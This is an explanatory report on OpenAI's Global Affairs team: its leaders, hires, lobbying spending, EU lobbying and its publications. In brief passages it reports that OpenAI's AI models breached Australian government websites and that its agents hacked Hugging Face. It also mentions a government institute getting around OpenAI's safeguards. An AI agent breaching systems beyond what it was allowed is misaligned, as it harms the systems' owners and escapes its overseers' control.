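# OpenAI's Global Affairs team and its publications, from Anna Makanju to Chris Lehane

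## What is OpenAI's Global Affairs team, and how did it work under Anna Makanju?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Its founders started it in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly to study whether artificial intelligence could harm humanity, and in 2019 it became a for-profit company with capped earnings, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023). A nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of that year.

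Global Affairs is OpenAI's team for dealing with governments, which other companies tend to call government relations or public policy. Its staff lobby, meeting legislators and officials to influence laws and rules. They also answer governments' formal inquiries, prepare executives for hearings and write position papers. Two of the company's job adverts, *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs* and *US Federal Affairs Lead, Global Affairs*, describe all of this work. The first also says that the team seeks to "further regulation, industry standards, and safe and beneficial development of AI tools". Few employers recruit lobbyists with a promise of more regulation, and OpenAI and its critics have argued since 2023 about whether the company's support for regulation is sincere.

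OpenAI needed such a team earlier than most young companies do, because lawmakers were drafting rules for its main product while the product was still new, and governments wanted to talk. David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, recalled that the company had three people for public policy when ChatGPT already had 100 million users. Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation* (June 2024) quotes him as saying that when somebody senior wanted a conversation, "there was nobody who could pick up the phone". OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) adds a reason of principle. It accepts that companies building the technology have a responsibility to be clear about their policy positions and how they advocate for them.

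### Makanju's career and dates

Anna Makanju ran this work from 2021 until August 2024. She earned a law degree at Stanford in 2004, clerked at international criminal tribunals and practised law at Cleary Gottlieb, then spent five months as an organiser for Barack Obama's first presidential campaign. According to Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju*, she went on to work on the former Yugoslav states at the Pentagon and served as chief of staff for European and NATO policy, Russia director at the National Security Council, policy adviser at the United Nations, and special adviser to Vice President Joe Biden on matters including the war in Ukraine.

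After the change of administration in 2017, she moved to SpaceX, where she worked on widening access to Starlink, its satellite internet service. In 2018 she went to Facebook. Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Anna Makanju* lists her job titles there as public policy manager for global elections and global policy manager for content regulation, and both subjects came up again at OpenAI.

Makanju joined OpenAI in September 2021, according to BusinessDay, and Stanford Law School gives the same year. She started as head of public policy. *OpenAI Appoints Political Veteran Chris Lehane as Head of Global Policy* (Agarwal, 2024) reported that she had been vice president of global affairs for three years when she handed over to Lehane in August 2024. She had been in charge for about that long, but probably didn't hold that title the whole time. The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington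 to Set the A.I. Agenda* still called her head of public policy in June 2023, while the Obama Foundation's speaker biography, *Anna Makanju*, listed her as vice president that same year. She was most likely promoted during 2023.

### Staff, offices and money

The team was tiny when ChatGPT became famous. According to Computing, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had three people in global affairs at the beginning of 2023 and 35 by June 2024, with plans for 50 by the end of that year. In June 2023, The New York Times described Makanju as leading "a small team of five policy experts", so most of the growth came in the twelve months after Altman's first appearance before the Senate.

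By mid-2024 the team had people in Belgium, Ireland, France, the United Kingdom, India, Singapore, Brazil and the United States, which made it the company's most international unit. OpenAI's first employee in India was a head of public policy, according to Phartiyal (2024), in *OpenAI makes first India hire*. James Hairston, who had spent a decade at Meta, was head of international policy by 2023, according to his Internet Governance Forum speaker page, *Jaimes Hairston*. There was also an elections group. In a transcript on archive.tw, OpenAI's Teddy Lee described it as part of "a team called Global Affairs led by Anna Makanju", and said that many of its recruits had worked in government in different regions.

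The central hire in Washington was Chan Park, previously Microsoft's senior director of congressional affairs. Park joined in October 2023 and registered as OpenAI's only in-house lobbyist, Bloomberg Law reported that December. Computing dates the hire a month later and describes the job as leading policy and partnerships for the United States and Canada. Liz Bourgeois followed in March 2024 to run policy communications, and was the company's first communications employee based in the capital, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Lehane arrived that April and took over global policy in August. The Washington office was still small after the November 2024 election, by which time Makanju had moved on. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration* reported that it had recently tripled to 12 people, which implies about four earlier.

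OpenAI relied on outside firms for the rest of its presence in Washington. DLA Piper began lobbying for it in October 2023. Akin Gump started on 21 November, during the upheaval over the board's brief removal of Altman. Its team included a former chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator at the firm Hogan Lovells, began lobbying for OpenAI in 2024. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article based on data from the research group OpenSecrets, OpenAI went from three contract lobbyists in 2023 to 15 in the first half of 2024, and its lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in all of 2023 to $800,000 in those six months. In the first quarter of 2024, OpenAI spent $340,000 and Meta spent $7.6 million.

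These filings do not reliably measure how much persuading OpenAI did. Bloomberg Law found that OpenAI had disclosed no lobbying of Congress before the last quarter of 2023. Yet by June of that year, Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress.

### The 2023 campaign for regulation

Those meetings began in January 2023, when Altman went to Washington to explain what ChatGPT could and could not do. He told policymakers that OpenAI was on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can think and understand at a human level. In May he had dinner with 60 members of the House and had ChatGPT draft a bill naming a post office after one of the hosts. The next morning, 16 May, he testified before a Senate panel and asked for a new federal agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards and audits,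 according to Quartz.

Altman then toured 17 cities in South America, Europe, Africa and Asia, including Rio, Lagos, Berlin and Tokyo. He met the French president, Emmanuel Macron, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the head of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. Fortune (2023) reported that at one stop a protester with a megaphone accused him of a Messiah complex while admirers inside queued for selfies. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* gives Makanju most of the credit for this "educational road show and charm offensive". Next is Africa quotes Michael McFaul, who had also worked for Obama, calling her the company's de facto foreign minister.

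The campaign made a good impression on Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and found Altman "willing, able and eager". Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, was warier. She told The New York Times that licensing and testing could favour established companies such as OpenAI, and that Altman was a stakeholder as well as an expert.

The fullest policy text of the period came out on 22 May, six days after the hearing. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. The tone is grave: "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive." They made three proposals:

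- The leading developers should coordinate, perhaps through a joint project run by governments or an agreed limit on how fast capability grows each year.
- An international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, should inspect, audit and restrict any effort above a set level of capability or computing power.
- Researchers should work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which the authors called an open problem.

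Makanju appears in the acknowledgements and not among the authors, so she had some hand in the text, though how much is unclear.

The same post says that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", and that the risks of existing systems "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies". This is compatible with the Senate testimony, since Altman had asked for licences only for the most powerful systems. But the strict rules were for a future technology, and OpenAI was asking for much lighter treatment of the products it was then selling. The reach of the strict rules depends largely on the threshold, for which the post gives no number.

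In July 2023 OpenAI and other companies joined the Biden administration's voluntary pledge to mitigate AI risks, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. OpenAI also helped found the Frontier Model Forum, where it compares safety practices with Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and requires "high risk" systems to meet rules on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the European Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. One official complained afterwards that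 OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

Three months later the company sent a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", it argued, about the model that preceded ChatGPT, though it accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. The paper contained several specific requests:

- Drop an amendment that would have made generative systems high risk if people could mistake their output for human work. OpenAI thought that the Act's labelling rules were enough.
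- Exempt minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.
- Let providers update a system quickly for safety reasons without a fresh official assessment.

The European Parliament approved its version of the Act on 14 June 2023, before a final round of negotiation. This version dropped the amendment, added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, and gave makers of "foundation models" (large general-purpose systems) a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for", said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, interpreted the white paper as OpenAI asking to be trusted to regulate itself while it was telling politicians to regulate it.

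OpenAI responded that it wrote the paper at the request of EU policymakers, that the Act had since changed a great deal, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI tools. A spokesperson added that the company had backed the separate category for foundation models.

The documents are solid evidence of what OpenAI asked for, but weaker evidence that its lobbying changed the law, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction with far more people. The white paper came eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, which complicates the charge that OpenAI said one thing in public and another in private. In May 2023 Altman also told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, a threat he soon withdrew. Perrigo names none of the staff involved, but Makanju had been head of public policy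 for about a year when the paper went out.

OpenAI's later actions are better evidence for the critics. Computing reported in 2024 that the company had opposed giving regulators access to pre-training data, the vast text collections a model first learns from. OpenAI argued that the smaller datasets used afterwards to tune a model are a better guide to its risks. The EU gave regulators access to training data in specific cases anyway.

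### Military work and elections in 2024

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Makanju explained why OpenAI had just removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms. She told reporters that the company was building cybersecurity tools with the US Defense Department and had held first talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she said the old wording was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and had led people to think that such projects were off limits. The company kept its ban on using its technology to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people. The change still alarmed AI safety advocates. Semafor saw a reason to doubt that the remaining ban would hold in Ukraine, where data-analysis software had helped artillery crews find Russian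 targets faster.

She still argued for international oversight. "We want a global regime that includes every country that thinks about catastrophic risk", she told the World Economic Forum's podcast, and cited Cold War nuclear inspections as proof that rivals can agree on oversight. Her example of a catastrophe was a rogue AI system setting off nuclear weapons. But she regretted how much time went on catastrophic risks. For everyday uses of AI, she preferred the approach of President Biden's executive order, under which each US agency writes guardrails for its own field. She did not think anyone should "trust companies to self-regulate".

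Responding to the suspicion that OpenAI wanted rules to keep rivals out, Makanju said that a company is accused of dodging consequences if it opposes regulation and of shutting out competitors if it supports it. She said the burden should fall only on firms that can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. This protects small companies but does less for a new competitor trying to reach the frontier, which was the case Schaake's objection covered.

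The election texts are much more practical. On 15 January OpenAI (2024) announced that it would not let people build applications for political campaigning or lobbying until it knew more about how persuasive its tools were, and that ChatGPT would send Americans with questions about voting procedure to an official website. In May it endorsed a bipartisan Senate bill against deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates in political advertising. Later that month Makanju (2024) wrote to Senator Mark Warner, who had asked what OpenAI was doing under an industry accord on elections. Her letter, which does not mention superintelligence, covers metadata that marks AI-generated images, a tool that detects images made with DALL·E 3, the company's image generator, and meetings with election officials in Europe, India, South Korea and Mexico. She admits that the detector does worse on altered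 images and on those from other companies' models.

By June 2024 some people in the industry had complained that OpenAI was replacing AI policy specialists with ordinary technology lobbyists. Makanju told the Financial Times that the team was not trying to "quash regulations", because "we don't have a goal of maximising profit".

OpenAI had no Global Affairs label for its policy writing in 2023. The superintelligence post is now under "Safety" on the company's website. *AI systems + Democracy Maps* (2023), a copy that a blogger made two days after publication, has the original labels, "Responsible AI, Safety & Alignment". The elections post is under "Company". Perrigo published the EU white paper alongside the article about it, and the letter to Warner is on the senator's website.

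## How did Chris Lehane take over, and who has staffed the team since?

Chris Lehane had been at OpenAI for about four months when he took over its policy work. On 30 August 2024, The New York Times reported that the company had made him vice president of global policy. In *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports*, Tanna described him as a member of the company's executive team and wrote that OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the appointment. It is less clear what job he had held since April, or whether OpenAI had hired him with this one in mind.

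OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company was restructuring the global affairs team to increase the impact of various departments as it entered a new phase of growth, Agarwal reported. That doesn't explain why Makanju stopped running the team. At the time, OpenAI was discussing a funding round that could value it at more than $100 billion, and was considering changes to its nonprofit structure that would suit investors better. Both plans gave it reasons to want an experienced political operator, but the company did not link them to the appointment.

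The handover was only partial at first. Makanju became vice president of global impact, with the job of making OpenAI's technology accessible to people around the world, but she was also to keep working with Lehane on policy and remain a key contact for governments. Lehane did not take her old title immediately, but by March 2025 he was signing OpenAI's submissions to the White House as vice president of global affairs. He later became chief global affairs officer, the title given in Aspen Security Forum's *Chris Lehane*, an undated speaker biography.

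Makanju left the company for its nonprofit parent in 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's board, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that she would join in mid-April as head of AI for civil society and philanthropy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) dates the announcement to 24 March. Her job is to help charities, philanthropic institutions and other civil society groups use AI. In *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, she opened the programme with a $100 million commitment to improving health outcomes. Taylor's description of the post does not mention governments, and Makanju no longer appears to have a part in OpenAI's lobbying.

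### Lehane's career

Lehane was a lawyer and spokesman in the Clinton White House, where he became known for opposition research (digging up damaging material on political opponents) and for handling crises. His nickname from those years, which Agarwal repeats, was "the master of disaster". He was later press secretary for Al Gore's 2000 presidential campaign and co-founded a strategic consultancy.

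He ran policy and communications at Airbnb from 2015 to 2021. The home-rental company depended on city governments to allow its business, and in his first year it spent heavily to defeat Proposition F, a San Francisco ballot measure that would have tightened limits on short-term rentals. He then moved into cryptocurrency as chief strategy officer and operating partner at Haun Ventures, an investment firm. The Aspen Security Forum biography also lists him as a board member of Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange. In the same period he helped shape Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, a political committee that can spend without limit on elections.

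These jobs were all outside AI, but each involved a young industry, hostile or undecided regulators, and a company willing to campaign publicly for the rules it wanted. Makanju's background was mostly in foreign policy and defence, so her contacts were more useful for a tour of foreign capitals than for a fight over a state bill. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI expected more fights of that kind, though the company itself cited only growth.

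### Global, federal and state policy

Ann O'Leary is now vice president of global policy, the title Lehane received in August 2024. Her title suggests that she reports to Lehane. She was previously chief of staff to California Governor Gavin Newsom. OpenAI is based in California, where legislators have written some of the most closely watched AI bills.

OpenAI's in-house federal lobbying team had four members in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying and legislation. They included Chan Park, who was the company's only in-house lobbyist at the end of 2023.

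The state team grew in September 2026. A spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, about three hires to the global affairs team:

- Jessica Schumer oversees policy and partnerships across the Northeast. She was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and then led Amazon's public policy work in New York. Her father is Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.
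- Caulder Harvill-Childs has the same job in the Southeast. He came from Meta, where he managed public policy, and had earlier worked for Jon Burns, the Republican speaker of the Georgia House.
- Thomas MacLellan leads state cyber defence policy. He has more than twenty years' experience in cybersecurity and public policy, including at the security companies Palo Alto Networks, Symantec and FireEye and at the National Governors Association.

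OpenAI filled its two regional posts with one person with Democratic ties and one with Republican ties, which makes sense for a company that needs votes in both New York and Georgia. The hires are also relevant to the 2024 complaint that OpenAI was replacing AI policy specialists with ordinary technology lobbyists. Schumer and Harvill-Childs came directly from policy jobs at other large technology companies, while MacLellan specializes in cybersecurity rather than AI policy.

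State work has become central because Lehane wants large states to pass similar AI laws, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". Curi says OpenAI influenced the AI transparency laws in California and New York. She doesn't explain how, and governors, legislators and rival companies also shaped those laws.

### National security, economics and investigations

Sasha Baker, a former acting head of the Pentagon's policy office, joined OpenAI to lead its national security policy. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, would join as senior counselor for national security modernization. In this advisory role, he is to help OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need, and to work with American allies on what the company calls "democratic AI".

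The announcement is labeled both Global Affairs and Company. The Global Affairs label suggests that Driscoll's work belongs with Lehane's, but the post describes him as working with senior leadership in general, so the connection is uncertain.

Driscoll had resigned from the Pentagon only two months earlier. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, thought the move could raise concerns about a conflict of interest. Driscoll oversaw the Army's modernisation and resources, and he now advises a company with an interest in both. This justifies scrutiny but does not show that he has broken any rule. Rogelberg also presents the appointment as part of OpenAI's trend of moving resources towards defence projects.

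In October 2024, soon after the handover, OpenAI named Aaron Chatterji as its first chief economist. He is a professor at Duke University and had been chief economist at the US Commerce Department.

Ben Nimmo, who joined OpenAI in 2024, investigates covert influence campaigns and did similar work at Meta. He and his colleagues look for propagandists who use ChatGPT, for instance to write comments for fake accounts. Their findings are useful to governments, but the work depends on monitoring OpenAI's own products, and it is unclear whether their unit reports to Lehane.

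### Asia-Pacific

Sanghyun Lee, OpenAI's most senior policy executive for the Asia-Pacific region, joined in April 2026 after six years at Google, where he had been global head of government affairs and public policy strategy for platforms and devices. From Singapore he led OpenAI's dealings with governments in Australia, Japan, Korea, India and South-East Asia. In October a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that he was leaving after about six months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026).

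The news came days after OpenAI had apologised because its AI models had breached Australian government websites. Lee's territory included Australia, but it was not clear why he was leaving or whether the breaches played a part. OpenAI declined to comment and Lee did not respond. OpenAI had opened offices in India, South Korea, Japan and Australia in recent years, and it now had to repair relations with at least one of those governments while its senior policy executive for the region was leaving.

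### Policy work outside Lehane's team

OpenAI also has a policy team outside Lehane's Global Affairs. In June 2026 the company hired Dean Ball, the architect of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team called Strategic Futures (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). The team reports to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, so Ball's statements do not necessarily represent Global Affairs.

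In December 2025, OpenAI hired George Osborne, who ran the British Treasury from 2010 to 2016, as head of OpenAI for Countries. He is based in London and leads the programme's work with national governments on AI infrastructure and adoption. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, announced the hire on social media, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). Lightcap said governments needed help understanding how AI fits into their economic strategy and into public services such as health care and education.

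It is uncertain whom Osborne reported to. The chief operating officer announced his hiring, which suggests that his programme belonged to the business side of the company, but executives often announce hires who will not report to them. In practice, business and policy work probably overlap. A government deciding whether to build a data centre with OpenAI may also be deciding how to regulate the company, and Osborne would be talking to many of the same ministers as Lehane's regional staff.

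### Communications in 2026

For much of 2026 Lehane also ran OpenAI's communications. Hannah Wong, the first chief communications officer, joined from Apple in 2021 and left at the end of January 2026. Lindsey Held Bolton, the vice president of communications, was originally going to lead the team in the interim and report to Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, according to Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company*.

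By November, however, Forlini (2026) was reporting in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* that Lehane had led the team since Wong's departure. Either OpenAI changed its plan early in the year, or Held Bolton handled the daily work and reported to Lehane instead of Rouch. In both cases, Lehane was responsible for the company's relations with governments and the press, much as he had been at Airbnb.

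The arrangement probably lasted longer than OpenAI intended. In the spring, OpenAI offered the permanent job to Jill Hazelbaker of Uber, who turned it down. Forlini's sources suspected that she did so partly because she was close to Uber's chief executive, wanted to stay on the East Coast for her family and already had a high salary. OpenAI brought in a recruiting firm over the summer, and in September it told Fortune that it was in no rush to fill the job. Lehane was therefore still in charge of communications in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and critics accused the company of not being open enough about its operations.

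Hazelbaker eventually accepted. On 3 November OpenAI announced that she would start as chief corporate affairs officer in early December, reporting to Greg Brockman, the company's president. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the role was new and broader than a typical communications chief's. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*, it covers communications, reputation, the corporate brand, social media, partnerships and efforts to build public trust.

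Government relations is not on that list, although Hazelbaker led both policy and communications at Uber under its co-founder Travis Kalanick. Constantin still described Lehane as the leader of OpenAI's global affairs work on 5 November. Three days earlier, *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) had called him policy chief in its headline and covered his memo on the next presidential election. He will most likely hand over communications in December and keep policy. Responsibility for "public trust" could still be disputed, because much of what Global Affairs publishes is also meant to persuade the public.

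### Headcount and lobbying spending

The June 2024 count appears to be the last dated one for the whole team. There is no record of whether OpenAI met its hiring target for that year, and information about hires since then is too scattered to give a total.

OpenAI spent just under $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about 70 percent more than in 2024, according to Raw Story. It spent a record $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $560,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It set another record in the second quarter with $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It disclosed lobbying on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy.

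OpenAI is still not a big spender by industry standards. Anthropic, a smaller rival, spent $1.6 million in the first quarter and nearly $2 million in the second. Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter, about five times as much as OpenAI. But the gap has narrowed quickly, since Meta outspent OpenAI by more than twenty to one in the first quarter of 2024.

Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year before. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the group that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The group notes that companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight. The totals don't show how much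 money supports each side, because the same filing covers lobbying for and against a bill. Federal filings also leave out lobbying in state capitals, so these figures don't include the work of Schumer, Harvill-Childs and MacLellan there.

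## What does the team publish, how often, and who writes it?

Global Affairs publishes mainly through its section of OpenAI's newsroom and through The Prompt, a free Substack newsletter. The newsroom section holds official announcements, policy papers and filings. The newsletter comes out about once a week and repackages some of the same material for people who work in Washington.

### The Global Affairs section

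The section holds several kinds of post:

- **Policy proposals.** On 3 June 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its public policy agenda.
- **Infrastructure announcements.** *Introducing Stargate UK*, about the British branch of the company's data-centre programme, came out on 16 September 2025.
- **Government partnerships.** OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) is dated 8 July.
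- **Appointments.** OpenAI announced Dan Driscoll's advisory role on 2 November 2026.
- **Reports on covert influence campaigns and other misuse.** OpenAI published an edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* in June 2025.
- **Responses to official consultations.** OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, on 12 June 2023.

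Some posts have little to do with lobbying. OpenAI's sitemap (a file that lists a website's pages for search engines) of 10 June 2026 includes a post explaining how ChatGPT protects privacy. Posts can also have two labels, as the Driscoll announcement does, so the section is not a complete or exclusive record of the team's work.

The section is aimed at readers well beyond Washington. Besides the main English version, its front page has 68 language and regional versions, including Kazakh, Somali and Irish. Translation varies by post. The 2023 consultation response has a Japanese version and two Spanish ones, while the June 2025 misuse report has no translations.

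### When the label and address appeared

OpenAI probably began using the Global Affairs label in the autumn of 2024. The earliest post known to carry it describes the company's approach to national security. OpenAI (2024) published that post under both Safety and Global Affairs on 24 October 2024, about eight weeks after Lehane took over. However, OpenAI could have added the label later, so the post's date does not prove when the label came into use.

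The web address is firmer evidence. For some time, each post's address in the section contained "global-affairs". OpenAI (2025) linked to one such address in a PDF about its voluntary safety commitments, dated 7 February 2025. Links in a PDF normally don't change after the file is made, so the address almost certainly existed by then. OpenAI also put PDFs in a folder with the same name, including its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan.

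Newer posts have the word "index" in that part of the address instead. OpenAI seems to have switched during the summer of 2025, since the misuse report from June has the old form and the Stargate UK post from September has the new one. It left the older posts at their original addresses, so searching web addresses for "global-affairs" finds the early posts but misses most of the later ones.

Two consultation responses, from June 2023 and March 2024, also have web addresses in the old format. OpenAI was not using the Global Affairs label for its policy writing in 2023, so it most likely moved at least the first response into the section later.

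### How many posts there are

There is no reliable public count of the section's posts by year. The table below is a sample of nine posts with a known month of publication that either display the label or have the old address. The comparison period is June to August, to avoid comparing a full year with a partial one.

| Year | Posts in the sample | Posts from June to August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 12 June | 1 |
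| 2024 | 27 March, 24 October | 0 |
| 2025 | June, 16 September | 1 |
| 2026 | 3 June, 8 July, 18 August, 2 November | 3 |

The March 2024 entry is OpenAI's response (2024) to a consultation on models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The August 2026 entry is OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026).

The sample is consistent with OpenAI publishing more in 2026, but it is too small to give a rate and is not random, because recent posts are easier to find. The true totals are certainly higher. For example, the sitemap lists posts on child safety, the 2026 elections and cybersecurity without publication dates.

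The sitemap gives a "lastmod" date for every page, but these dates record edits, so counting them wouldn't show how often the team publishes. The consultation response from June 2023 has a lastmod date of 18 May 2026, and two other old posts have times within 47 seconds of it. A person or, more likely, a program was updating old pages in a batch.

Even the date at the top of a post may not be when it was first published. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is dated 9 June 2026, but that is the date of an update thanking readers for more than 400 responses, so the original must have been online for some time before then. A better count would need copies of the section's front page saved at regular intervals since 2024.

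### How The Prompt began, and how often it appears

OpenAI probably launched its newsletter, The Prompt, in the second half of May 2025. OpenAI's *The Prompt*, a page on the website of its OpenAI Forum community, lists 30 issues in what looks like rough order of publication. "Welcome to The Prompt" is second, and the twelfth is OpenAI's *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), which came out on 5 August. If the newsletter was weekly from the start, counting back from that issue puts the first one around 20 May.

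Newsletter directory Reletter's entry for *The Prompt* is consistent with that estimate. On 17 June 2026 it listed 58 issues, the latest from six days earlier, and gave the newsletter's start as "a year ago". From 20 May 2025 to 11 June 2026 is just over 55 weeks, or about 1.05 issues a week. If the first issue came out a month later than estimated, the rate would be about 1.1.

By August 2025 readers could choose between a weekly US edition, a monthly EU edition or both. It is unclear whether Reletter's count of 58 issues includes the EU edition. If it does, about a dozen could be European, and the US edition must have skipped roughly one week in six.

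The newsletter may have had another name at first. The address of the Reletter entry contains "chatagi", which looks like a combination of ChatGPT and AGI, and the team describes its members in its profile as "working out AGI for ourselves and others". But there is no known issue under that name, and it could equally be a Substack username that the team never used as a title.

### What an issue contains

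OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, from late February 2026, is a typical issue from the newsletter's first year. The tag "AI for DC" appears under the title. The text opens with the newsletter's usual greeting, "AI isn't well understood, but we learn a lot in our work", which also appears in OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front*, one of the earliest issues. Three bullet points then preview the contents, and each item after them has a one-word label.

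The first item, under "Data", reports that four in five Americans agree that AI is a top national security matter, and cites "our Panterra public opinion research". It gives no sample size, date or question wording, so readers cannot judge how reliable the figure is.

"News" is the longest item. It summarises a report on misuse of ChatGPT that OpenAI released the same day, and focuses on one user with links to Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that it could not verify everything in the user's own reports. "Insight" then explains how the company responded when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a way around OpenAI's safeguards.

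The issue ends with notices for the OpenAI Forum and OpenAI Academy, the company's free training programme, along with a disclosure that the firm Base Three made the graphics using ChatGPT. The disclosure does not cover the text, so it is unclear whether the team also uses ChatGPT to write.

Other issues use different labels. "Policy" items set out what OpenAI wants from legislators, such as a framework for youth safety laws in OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, from February 2026. An August 2025 issue also had a "Prompt" item, which suggested that readers ask ChatGPT about the difference between open-weights and open-source models.

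Many issues include figures on how people use ChatGPT. *With Power Comes Responsibility*, for instance, reports that self-employed people with no staff are about four times as likely as other users to ask for financial and tax guidance. These figures are potentially more valuable than the polling because hardly anyone outside OpenAI has comparable data. That also makes them hard for outsiders to check, and OpenAI chooses which ones to publish.

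### Changes in 2026

In May 2026 the team used its newsletter, The Prompt, to endorse legislation for the first time. *Intelligence as a Utility* backed the federal Kids Online Safety Act and an Illinois bill on frontier AI safety. Until then, the team had used the newsletter to argue for policies without asking readers to support a particular bill.

The format changed that summer. The 11 June issue still had the old greeting, but by August the team had replaced it with a promise to recap recent updates and share "what's top of mind for us". The August issue also introduced a video in which Lehane and Morgan Dwyer, the head of policy development, discuss the week's news. It included a "Perspective" item on OpenAI's revenue, more than half of which now comes from business customers, and a "Weekly wrap" of short notices on subjects ranging from an 8-gigawatt infrastructure project in Ohio to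 press coverage of how ChatGPT can help parents save money on school supplies.

This mix is broader than the February issue's, and more of it concerns OpenAI's products and finances. That may be partly because Lehane was responsible for communications at the time.

### Who writes it

Most issues have no individual byline. Substack lists the author as "OpenAI Global Affairs", whose profile describes its members as "DC people @OpenAI". The team has said many of the newsletter's authors and contributors are former journalists, but it has not named them as a group.

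Some items are signed. In the February issue on democratic defence, Sasha Baker signed the item on Chinese influence operations, and Richard Johnson, the national security risk mitigation lead, signed the one on safeguards. Earlier that month, Josh Achiam announced in The Prompt that he had become OpenAI's chief futurist, a job studying how the world will change in response to AI. The same issue included Baker's commentary on a paper that Achiam wrote with several colleagues, including Anna Makanju.

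Adam Cohen's role is less clear. OpenAI's summary of "About that AI bubble" reports Cohen's view that there is hype around AI but also lasting value. The issue therefore mainly presents Cohen's views, but Cohen may not have written it.

At least one issue, *Special Edition*, carries Lehane's byline instead of the team's usual one. In it, he offers advice to candidates in the 2026 midterm elections. The essay is labeled personal, and he writes that he gave the advice "in my personal capacity". But OpenAI sent it to its newsletter subscribers and introduced him by his OpenAI title. The disclaimer means that OpenAI has not formally adopted the ideas, but it does little to separate the essay from the company.

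Lehane also signs formal filings, including one he sent to Michael Kratsios at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 27 October 2025 (Lehane, 2025). The signer takes responsibility for such a document, but staff often draft it. Most newsroom posts have no named author.

The reports on influence campaigns come from the Intelligence and Investigations team, where Ben Nimmo is principal investigator, according to an OpenAI speaker biography. That team's work appears in the Global Affairs section, and Baker summarised some of it for the newsletter.

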